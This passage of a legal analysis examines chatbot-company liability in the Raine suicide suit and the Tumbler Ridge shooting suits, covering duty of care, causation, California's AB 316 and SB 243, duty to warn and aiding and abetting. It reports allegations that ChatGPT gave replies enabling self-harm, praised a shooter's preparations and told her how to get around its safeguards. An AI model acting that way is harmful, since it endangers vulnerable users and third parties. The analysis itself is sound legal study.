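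A companion-like chatbot has some of these features. A user may rely on it as a confidant, only the company can change its safeguards, and the company earns money from continued use. But ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are hardly a limited group, and an adult can stop using it at any time. The argument is stronger for children, because the law does not expect them to protect themselves as well as adults do.

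Two precedents favour OpenAI. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a young man died by suicide after his pastors had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a psychiatrist, even if they know of the danger, because such a duty could discourage people from offering help. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying drugs from someone he had met on a discussion site that recommended groups and sent alerts. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that these features did not create a special relationship.

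*Dyroff* and *Nally* are easier to distinguish when the complaint concerns ChatGPT's own replies. The drug dealer in *Dyroff* was another user, and the pastors in *Nally* offered free counselling to members of a congregation rather than selling subscriptions to the public. If the only complaint were that the user confided in ChatGPT and it didn't call anyone, *Nally* would be a serious obstacle. The same problem arises, with further complications, when someone other than the user is in danger.

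### How common are users in crisis?

Once there is a duty, a jury must decide how much care was reasonable, which depends partly on how many users are at risk. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of its users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, applied OpenAI's rate for psychosis and mania to 900 million weekly users and got 630,000 people. The last column of this table extends his calculation to the other rates.

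| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The share of messages in the first row also covers suicidal thoughts without a plan. These figures come from OpenAI's own detection methods, and because the conditions are so rare, a small change in definition can change the figures a lot. They do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a year, so any service this large would have many such users. But the figures make it very hard for OpenAI to argue now that it can't foresee these conversations. They are weaker evidence of what it knew when Adam was using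 ChatGPT, because it published them six months after he died.

### The Hand rule

Learned Hand's formula, which also underlies the risk-utility test for products, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour when the man in charge had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Hand weighed the burden of keeping someone aboard against the expected loss, and held that the owner should have had someone there during working hours. When several precautions are possible, it makes sense to compare the burden each one adds with the safety it adds.

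Suppose a company considers having trained staff review conversations that a detector flags for suicidal intent. At OpenAI's rate, about 150 of every 100,000 weekly users show such signs. If the detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 149 people correctly and 999 wrongly. About seven in eight flags would be wrong, even with such an accurate detector, because so few users show signs of suicidal intent.

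If each review costs $5, the company pays about $5,700 a week for these users. At $13 million a life, the reviews are worth their cost if they prevent at least one death for about every 340,000 people in crisis they reach. But strangers would also read 999 private conversations a week from people who weren't in danger. If the lost privacy is valued at $20 per conversation, the reviews must prevent at least one death for about every 75,000 people in crisis. Nobody has published the actual rate. An automatic message with a crisis line costs almost nothing, so a company that omits it has little excuse. The benefit of the reviews should then include only deaths that the message would not have prevented.

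In California, the judge tells jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Jurors don't see this formula, and the lawyers argue about costs and risks in ordinary language.

### What evidence sets the standard?

A company's own rules are often the best place to start in deciding how much care it owes. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court let jurors consider a police department's safety rules as evidence of what careful driving required. Breaking an internal rule is evidence of carelessness but doesn't prove it conclusively, since a company could otherwise protect itself by writing no rules. Such evidence may help the Raine family more than their argument that OpenAI weakened its instructions. Even the later rules told ChatGPT not to enable self-harm, so if the transcripts show that it did, its replies broke OpenAI's own rules.

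The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved away from flat refusals to keep users engaged. OpenAI could argue that the change was better care, because a person who confides suicidal thoughts and receives only "I can't answer that" may feel more alone. The family's case depends more on whether OpenAI tested what would happen over thousands of messages than on its decision to have the model keep talking.

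Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and known risks, before or soon after releasing the model. OpenAI's August 2024 card for GPT-4o has a section on emotional reliance, which reports that some early testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." Because the card appeared a month before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that nobody had thought of the risk, though it can argue that it was studying the problem openly.

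Frontier safety frameworks, in which developers promise to test for dangerous abilities before release, are less useful for establishing a duty of care to users because they mainly cover catastrophes such as biological attacks. OpenAI's framework also tracked the risk of a model becoming too persuasive until the company dropped that category in April 2025. A family suing OpenAI might use the framework to show that the company knew how to delay a release for safety reasons, though the framework's tests were not meant to protect users such as lonely teenagers.

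A company's unpublished records may be the most important evidence of which dangers it knew about. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects plaintiffs to seek safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. When he refused to pause the federal suit over a user who killed his mother and himself, Judge Seeborg noted that knowledge of one danger doesn't prove knowledge of another. According to Daily Journal, failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ for self-harm and harm to others.

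Four of the first eight coordinated suits also plead negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under this doctrine, a plaintiff can show carelessness by proving that the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. The petition to coordinate the cases, on file with the Superior Court of California, cites the crimes of assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter. Assisting suicide is a poor fit because it requires someone to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and a model's reply is not a deliberate act by anyone at the company.

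### Did the conversation cause the death?

In California, a defendant's conduct counts as a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. A company that carelessly injures a vulnerable person is liable even if a stronger person would have been unhurt, so OpenAI's evidence that Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts is not a complete defense. The evidence helps OpenAI only if it suggests that Adam would have died anyway.

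Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which broke the chain of causation between a careless defendant and the death. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a leading California case, described when a defendant can still be liable. If the defendant's negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse, the death is not an independent act. If the defendant meant to cause serious mental distress, the plaintiff need only show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Courts also hold hospitals and jails liable when they had taken charge of someone and had a duty to prevent suicide. Under a newer approach, in the American Law Institute's third Restatement, the test is whether the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless.

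The newer approach is the easiest for the family, because if OpenAI was careless in failing to protect suicidal users, a user's suicide is the harm to expect. The uncontrollable-impulse exception would require psychiatrists to reconstruct the state of mind of someone they never met. Showing that OpenAI intended to distress its users would be harder still.

### General and specific causation

In cases about drugs and chemicals, judges distinguish between general causation, whether the substance can cause the illness, and specific causation, whether it caused this person's illness. Suits that blame a psychiatric illness on ChatGPT are likely to raise both questions. In their petition, the plaintiffs allege that chatbots can cause psychosis and cite clinical papers, but a judge deciding whether to admit expert testimony may ask whether those papers show causation or only describe patients who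 used chatbots while they became ill.

General causation is easier to establish in the suicide cases, because few people doubt that encouragement can affect a suicidal person. It is harder to show how much a particular conversation mattered.

OpenAI may hold the best evidence on whether its chatbot can worsen a suicidal user's condition. It changed the chatbot's instructions on self-harm in May 2024 and February 2025, each time for a huge number of users at once. Comparing how suicidal users behaved just before and just after each change would show much more than one boy's history, because his rising use could as easily be a result of his worsening condition as a cause of it. OpenAI can object that it changed other things at the same time and that chats don't show who later came to harm.

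### What can chat logs prove?

Few earlier suicide cases had evidence like the transcripts in *Raine*. They record what Adam told ChatGPT, what it replied and when, so they can show that a warning sign came before a dangerous reply. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help also comes from the transcripts, which show when each referral occurred. To a jury, a hundred referrals spread over thousands of chats, with harmful replies in between, would look very different from a referral every time Adam mentioned suicide.

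A transcript can't show what would have happened if the model had replied differently, and it leaves out most of what happened at home, at school or on other websites. People write fiction with chatbots and exaggerate to them, so their messages don't always describe what they feel. A transcript also doesn't include the model's hidden instructions or the scores that its safety filters gave each message. According to the family's original complaint, OpenAI's filters flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. Such evidence bears more on what the company could have known than on why he died.

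Either side can also quote selectively. OpenAI says the Raine family did, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says such cases involve private information that requires sensitivity. Sealing protects Adam's privacy but prevents the public from checking whether the full record supports OpenAI's account.

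### Misuse, terms of use and arbitration

OpenAI blames the death partly on "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by the games magazine PC Gamer. California accepts misuse as a defence to a product claim when the use was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide is not such a use, particularly when the company has written instructions for that situation. Misuse could still reduce an award under comparative fault, even if OpenAI is liable.

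OpenAI's usage policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and its terms of use bar under-18s who lack a parent's permission. The terms also limit OpenAI's liability and state that use of the service is "at your sole risk", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported. These clauses give OpenAI weak protection against the Raine family's suit. California lets a minor cancel most contracts, and if the minor dies, Family Code section 6710 passes that right to the heirs. California courts also refuse to enforce releases from gross negligence, as the state Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). The terms could offer more protection against an adult suing over ordinary negligence, because California enforces some releases of those claims, such as the ones gyms ask members to sign.

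OpenAI's American terms also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. Bereaved relatives usually sue for their own loss and didn't sign the contract, so California courts often let their wrongful death claims stay in court. A survivor suing over their own breakdown has less protection against arbitration. At the Senate hearing where Megan Garcia testified, another mother said Character Technologies had tried to force her son's case into arbitration. She said the terms, which he had accepted at fifteen, capped the company's liability at $100. Arbitration would also keep these disputes out of public view and set no precedents.

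### AB 316: the model did it

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still raise other defences, dispute causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence that someone else was at fault.

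Hilbert's paper supplies a rationale for such a rule without relying on the statute. Before a model learns anything, people choose the objective that training will optimise. They then choose the data, the setting in which to offer the model and how to monitor it. Hilbert concludes that every output traces back to human decisions, and he would grade each decision-maker's responsibility by how specific and foreseeable their intent was. That explains why "the model did it" is a bad excuse, but a plaintiff must still prove that at least one of the decisions was careless.

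The distinction in AB 316 will be hard to enforce because a company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen a reply. That argument closely resembles the claim that the model acted on its own, but it shifts attention to what the company tested and knew. The statute probably matters little in *Raine*, because OpenAI's reported defences concern Adam's conduct and circumstances rather than the model's independence, and he died before the law took effect.

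### SB 243: companion chatbots

SB 243, which also took effect on January 1, 2026, sets specific duties for companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. SB 243 may or may not cover ChatGPT, but the memory and mannerisms the Raine family complains about are similar to the features in the statutory definition.

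An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they refer users to crisis services.

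Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That gives people a reason to sue over violations that caused little financial loss. A bereaved family must still show that the violation caused the injury. A company that has a protocol may have complied with the statute even if the protocol fails in a particular case. The statute leaves other legal duties in place, so a family can argue in a negligence claim that reasonable care required more.

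One of the newest coordinated suits shows how far SB 243 and negligence law could diverge. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after SB 243 took effect. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, according to The San Francisco Focal. SB 243 requires neither step, so the family would have to argue that negligence law does. If the family also sued under SB 243, it would have to show that OpenAI broke one of the statute's listed duties, and OpenAI could object that the statute does not protect a user in Lebanon.

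## Must a company warn others about a dangerous user?

The families in *Raine* and the other suicide suits say that OpenAI failed the person who was using ChatGPT. The people a ChatGPT user shot in Tumbler Ridge took no part in her conversations, so to win they have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to strangers. American law rarely holds one person responsible for what another chooses to do.

### The account, the ban and the shooting

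In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, at eighteen, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About two dozen other people were injured.

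OpenAI admits that it banned her first account, that she opened a second, and that it did not call the police. Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not called, but his apology is not an admission that the law required it to.

Seven victims or their families sued in April. On September 2, thirty people who had been at the school also filed complaints, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits were filed because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued on September 21, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the national force that polices much of British Columbia, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C.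 sues OpenAI*, 2026). The suits, in federal court in San Francisco, allege negligence. The victims also claim aiding and abetting, which depends on what OpenAI knew.

The two sides disagree about most of what happened inside the company. The table draws on Bond's reporting, on EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) and on Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

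| Point | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers concluded in June 2025 | They saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP | Reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police | Bond; EconoTimes |
| Who decided against a call | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled the reviewers, and Altman approved | Denied: Lehane had no part in the decision, and investigators do not report to him | Bond |
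| The second account | She continued her conversations there | Admitted, but OpenAI learned of it only after the shooting | Bond |
| Updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 | They made violent content easier for her to get | Denied: she complained about the updates, and her use then fell by more than 90 per cent | Bot Mutiny |

The allegation about Lehane is weaker than the rest because the complaint makes it "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but has no first-hand evidence yet. The claim that staff disagreed has support outside the complaints, since the Wall Street Journal had reported that employees debated alerting the police and decided against it. For negligence, it hardly matters who made the final decision, because a company is responsible for what all its employees do at work. It matters more for punitive damages, which in California require malice, oppression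 or fraud by an officer, director or managing agent.

### Where the suits stand

In September, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In December, it also asked the court to dismiss them, saying it had no duty to alert the police. No judge had ruled on either argument by early December.

In the only substantial ruling so far, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the chat logs wholesale. She allowed narrow redactions, including for operational guidance about weapons, and left the complete logs for a later decision. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when a service may disclose its users' messages, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. She described ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central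 issue in the cases, but did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

### The therapist exception

The rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger also means that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn the people it threatens. The exception is again a special relationship, either with the potential victim, as in *Regents*, or with the dangerous person. The students at Tumbler Ridge had no such relationship with OpenAI, so the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI had one with the shooter.

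The model for a duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman when she came back from a trip. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. No one warned Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

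California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim or telling the police. The court also held that the campus police, who had detained the patient and released him, had no duty to warn the victim because they had no special relationship with either person.

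In 1985, California's legislature narrowed the rule. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states differ, and a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). That decision may help OpenAI in the Florida State University case, where the company also denies any duty to warn, according to Law360.

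### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a therapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, Bot Mutiny reports. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

Precedent favours OpenAI on the comparison with therapists. A therapist examines a patient, has training in judging danger and can sometimes start the process of committing someone to hospital. OpenAI could only close an account. The third Restatement lists the relationships that create a duty to protect outsiders: a parent with a dependent child, a custodian with a person in custody, some employers with their employees, and a mental health professional with a patient. The list is open to additions, but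 the court in *Nally* refused to treat even pastors who counselled a suicidal man as therapists.

The plaintiffs can reply that *Tarasoff* rested on what the therapist had learned in confidence, and that OpenAI had learned something similar. They also allege that trained reviewers judged the danger, which is closer to a professional assessment than anything in *Nally*. This argument works for the flagged account, but it would be much weaker for a user whose messages no employee had read, because the company would then have only an automated assessment.

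The 1,800 refusals could help or hurt OpenAI. They are evidence of care in how ChatGPT replied, but they could also show that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected requests they shouldn't answer. How strongly they show this depends on what she asked, because a model may also refuse sexual content or medical questions, and the total does not separate those from requests about violence. The count also doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote when it did not refuse.

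### Did ChatGPT add to the danger?

A defendant that created or increased a danger owes ordinary care to anyone it might foreseeably hurt, even without a special relationship. In *Weirum*, the Los Angeles radio contest case, the driver who died had no connection with the station, but the court did not require one because the station's own broadcasts had prompted the teenagers to race.

The plaintiffs' best route is therefore to sue over ChatGPT's replies as well as OpenAI's failure to call. According to the Canadian Press, Mother Jones has reported conversations in which ChatGPT praised her preparations and told her how to get around its safeguards. If the logs confirm this, a court could treat the replies as OpenAI's own conduct. That theory may also support a duty to call. Under the second Restatement, someone who realises that their own act has created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable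 care to prevent the harm, even if the act seemed harmless at the time.

But supplying something that a criminal finds useful does not always count as creating the danger. In *Doe v. Uber Technologies* (2022), three women who had been abducted and assaulted by men posing as Uber drivers argued that Uber's app made the scheme easy. A California appeals court held that Uber owed them no duty because crimes by impostors, even if foreseeable, were not a necessary part of its business. OpenAI can argue that attacks by its users are not a necessary part of its business either. The plaintiffs would respond that Uber's app, unlike OpenAI's chatbot, was not used to discuss the attackers' plans.

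Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the replies made a difference. The reported 90 per cent fall in her use would help OpenAI, since it suggests that she planned much of the attack elsewhere. It would help less if the replies that mattered came before the fall.

### Did OpenAI take on the job of protecting people?

People who volunteer to protect others can be liable if they do it carelessly. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, which California takes from section 324A of the second Restatement, the plaintiff must show that the defendant agreed to provide a service it should have recognised as necessary to protect other people. The plaintiff must also prove one of three things: that the defendant's carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed to the victim, or that reliance on the service led to the injury.

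OpenAI set up a team to investigate threats, and it said in August 2025 that it might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police, which supports the first step. The remaining steps are harder to show. Apparently nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew about the June review, so nobody there relied on it, and OpenAI had not taken over a duty that the police or the school owed.

The remaining ground is increased risk, and *Paz v. State of California* (2000) is a serious obstacle to it. A motorcyclist crashed at a dangerous junction where developers were late installing traffic lights. California's Supreme Court held that the developers were not liable, because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous. Likewise, if OpenAI had never reviewed the account, the police would still not have known about it. The plaintiffs would have to argue that the ban increased the danger, for example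 by teaching her to be more careful on the second account. No public evidence shows that it did.

*Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), an older California case, may suit the plaintiffs' story better. A man ran into a bar and told the bartender that someone had threatened a customer at the saloon across the road. He asked the bartender to call the police or let him do it. The bartender refused, and the customer was shot dead. The appeals court let the dead man's son sue, reasoning that a business should not obstruct someone else's call for help. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs similarly allege that investigators wanted to call the police and their superiors stopped them. The comparison has two weaknesses. The threat in *Soldano* was minutes old, while the shooting came eight months after OpenAI's review. The would-be caller in *Soldano* was also an outsider, whereas a company that overrules its own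 staff has arguably just decided not to call.

### Negligent entrustment

Someone who gives a dangerous person something they are likely to misuse can be liable for negligent entrustment. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had begged a Missouri gun shop not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one, and she shot her father. Missouri's Supreme Court allowed the mother's negligent entrustment claim to proceed.

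Negligent entrustment is probably the weakest of the plaintiffs' theories. After the flag, OpenAI knew something about Van Rootselaar, but it responded by banning her from ChatGPT, so the claim would have to concern her second account. It would depend on whether OpenAI should have recognised her, perhaps by her email address, device or payment details. A company that bans someone and then lets them straight back in without checking is open to criticism. But the doctrine concerns tangible goods, so the parties would again argue over whether a chatbot is a product. The entrusted thing also normally has to cause the injury, and she shot her victims with guns that OpenAI had not supplied.

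### Must the victims have been identifiable?

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. Within a day he killed a five-year-old. California's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, the neighbourhood's parents or the boy's mother. It reasoned that a general warning about a threat to an unnamed child would do little good and would burden the county's system for releasing offenders.

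The public accounts of the Tumbler Ridge complaints refer to a threat against "real people" but do not say that Van Rootselaar had named her school or her family by June 2025. If she had not, *Thompson* is a strong precedent for OpenAI, but a name or a place in the logs would considerably strengthen the plaintiffs' position. The heirs of the Connecticut woman whose son killed her have a stronger argument on this point, because they allege that ChatGPT helped direct his delusions at her.

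*Thompson*'s identifiable-victim rule makes less sense for a tip to the police about a named suspect than for a general alarm to the public. Police who know where a suspect lives can visit, ask about guns and speak to the family without knowing whom the suspect intends to harm. The rule also applies only to duties based on a special relationship. If a court holds that ChatGPT's replies created the danger, the plaintiffs need only show that people like them were foreseeably at risk, as the driver was in *Weirum*.

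### California or British Columbia?

Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI argued in its September motions that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are in the province. The list also suggests whom else OpenAI may blame for the shooting.

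An American court can decline a case that a foreign court is much better placed to hear. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court sent a suit over a plane crash in Scotland to the Scottish courts. It held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local plaintiff's, and that less favourable foreign law is not usually a reason to keep the case. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI made the decision they complain about at its headquarters. OpenAI also says that British Columbia's interest far outweighs California's, but the province has chosen to sue in California.

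If the suits stay in California federal court, Judge Corley must still decide whether California or British Columbia law governs. Federal courts follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. Under California's rules, the judge considers whether the two laws differ, whether each place has a real interest in applying its own, and whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied. California has an interest in how companies in San Francisco handle threats, and British Columbia has one in compensating people hurt there. The judge may apply one place's law to duty and the other's to damages.

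Canadian law is also generally reluctant to impose duties to protect strangers. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party had no duty to a road user whom a drunk guest injured. But the court listed situations that can create a duty to act, including when a defendant invites others into a risk it created or controls, or runs a business that carries responsibilities to the public. The plaintiffs could argue that ChatGPT fits either situation. In *Rankin's Garage* (2018), however, the same court found no duty to a teenager hurt in a car that he and a friend had stolen from an unsecured garage, because no evidence showed that the garage should have foreseen injury as well as theft.

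The choice between California and British Columbia may affect damages more than it affects whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. California lets a jury compensate parents for the loss of a child's love and companionship. British Columbia mostly limits bereaved families to compensation for financial loss, which is small when a child dies. Canada also caps awards for pain and suffering at a little under half a million Canadian dollars. Moving the case to Canada would therefore greatly reduce what OpenAI would have to pay if it lost.

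### The arithmetic of a duty to report

If a court held that chatbot companies must report dangerous users, most of the burden would come from how rare such users are. In an example with invented rates, 900 of 900 million users will attack someone this year, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 891 dangerous people and about 900,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in a thousand is right.

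If the company reported every flag and police spent five hours on each, the work would take about 2,500 full-time officers. Most of the people they visited would be novelists, gamers, angry teenagers or people describing unwanted thoughts, and an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can itself cause harm.

Human review changes the result. Suppose one reviewer keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and dismisses 99 per cent of the wrong ones, and a second reviewer does equally well with the remaining flags.

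| Who decides | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 891 | about 900,000 | 0.1% |
| Detector and one reviewer | about 802 | about 9,000 | 8% |
| Detector and two reviewers | about 722 | about 90 | 89% |

At ten minutes a conversation, the first review would take about 150,000 hours, the work of a little over eighty full-time staff. OpenAI could afford that. If the police prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about, one review leads to about 112 needless visits for each attack prevented, while two reviews lead to about one needless visit. But the second review would miss another 80 dangerous users, which would mean about eight more attacks.

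The last row is too optimistic. Both reviewers read the same transcript, so a story that fools the first will often fool the second. Real reviewers would also have to recognise danger months in advance, and the false alarms that reach them are the ones that look most like real threats.

As with reviews for suicidal intent, employees would read harmless people's private conversations, in this case about 900,000 of them. Some users might stop confiding. Roughly 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and many of them may not know that a rule about threats to others would not apply to them. If 1 per cent of them stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts, 13,500 people a week would lose a chance to be referred to help.

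Justice William Clark raised a similar objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent, warning that patients would avoid treatment or hold back and that violence would rise. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in 2014 by comparing homicide rates across American states. He found about 5 per cent more homicides where therapists had a mandatory duty to warn. That seems a very large effect for a rule that affects so few killers, and states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives.

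These figures are a strong argument against requiring a company to report whatever its software flags. They are a much weaker defense of OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because that account had already reached human reviewers. A narrower duty, similar to California's rule for therapists, would apply only when trained reviewers conclude that a user seriously threatens other people. It would not affect most private conversations.

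Federal law already imposes a duty based on knowledge for one kind of content. Online services must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. Such a duty can give a company a reason not to look, which is a problem for any liability rule meant to improve safety. It would still leave a jury to decide the hardest question in the Tumbler Ridge suits, which is when a company must call the police. OpenAI says the danger had to be imminent before it would call, and the plaintiffs will say that a call could have done the most good after a credible threat eight months before the shooting.

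## When does answering a user count as aiding and abetting?

A company with no duty to report a dangerous user may still be liable for helping that user. The Tumbler Ridge victims therefore claim aiding and abetting as well as negligence. The aiding and abetting claim does not require a special relationship between OpenAI and the shooter, because the rule against helping someone commit a tort protects everybody. But the plaintiff has to prove what the company actually knew, because carelessness is not enough.

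Aiding and abetting also requires a wrong by someone else, which rules out the claim in most of the suicide suits against chatbot companies. A person who dies by suicide has not committed a tort against anyone, so there is no wrongdoer for the company to have helped. Families like the Raines have to rely on negligence and product liability instead.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

The usual statement of the rule is section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It makes a person liable for harm that someone else causes if the person knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and gives the other "substantial assistance or encouragement". The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

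Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor, while burgling his house. Linda Hamilton had lived with Welch for five years. She typed his letters to the people who bought his stolen gold and silver, kept the accounts and took in payments. She was nowhere near the house that night and said she had not known how he made his money. The court held her liable for the death, and set out what a plaintiff must show:

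- the person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury
- when giving the help, the defendant was generally aware of having a role in illegal or tortious activity
- the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the main wrong

The court thought it enough that Hamilton knew Welch was committing some sort of property crime at night, since violence is a foreseeable risk of such crime. She did not have to know about the burglary, or even that he was a burglar. The court weighed six factors to decide whether help is substantial, and some of them fit a chatbot company better than others.

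| Factor | Linda Hamilton | A chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Selling stolen goods for years takes bookkeeping | Some wrongs depend on advice or writing, others hardly at all |
| Amount of help | Letters, accounts and payments | Anything from one sentence to thousands of replies |
| Presence at the time | Absent | Absent, though a chat may end minutes before |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | His partner | Supplier to one of hundreds of millions of users |
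| State of mind | Knew the business was criminal | Often no employee has read the conversation |
| Length of the help | Five years | From minutes to many months |

### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

The Supreme Court interpreted *Halberstam* in a terrorism case. After an ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 federal statute. The statute covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, that their algorithms recommended ISIS posts, and that the companies removed too few of those posts.

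The companies won unanimously in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that judges should use *Halberstam*'s factors to decide whether the defendant's conduct amounted to "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, not treat them as a checklist. Without that limit, he warned, people who merely deliver mail could be liable for the tortious messages in it.

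Several facts weakened the family's case. The companies treated ISIS like any other user, and their algorithms matched posts of any kind to users who seemed likely to watch them. The family didn't allege that the gunman had used the platforms or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack. Their remaining complaint was that the companies had not removed ISIS. Thomas wrote, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, that even if the companies had some duty to do so, that duty would not turn their "distant inaction" into knowing and substantial assistance.

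The Court left room for some claims. Knowledge and assistance work "in tandem", as Tomaszewski explains in an analysis for the Charity & Security Network, so a defendant who gives a great deal of help may be liable on weaker proof of knowledge, and vice versa. Thomas also left open the possibility of liability on different facts, such as a company providing routine services in an unusual way.

### Guns and music downloads

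In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their products, but not if the makers knowingly took part in illegal sales. Mexico said the makers knew which dealers were selling illegally and kept supplying them.

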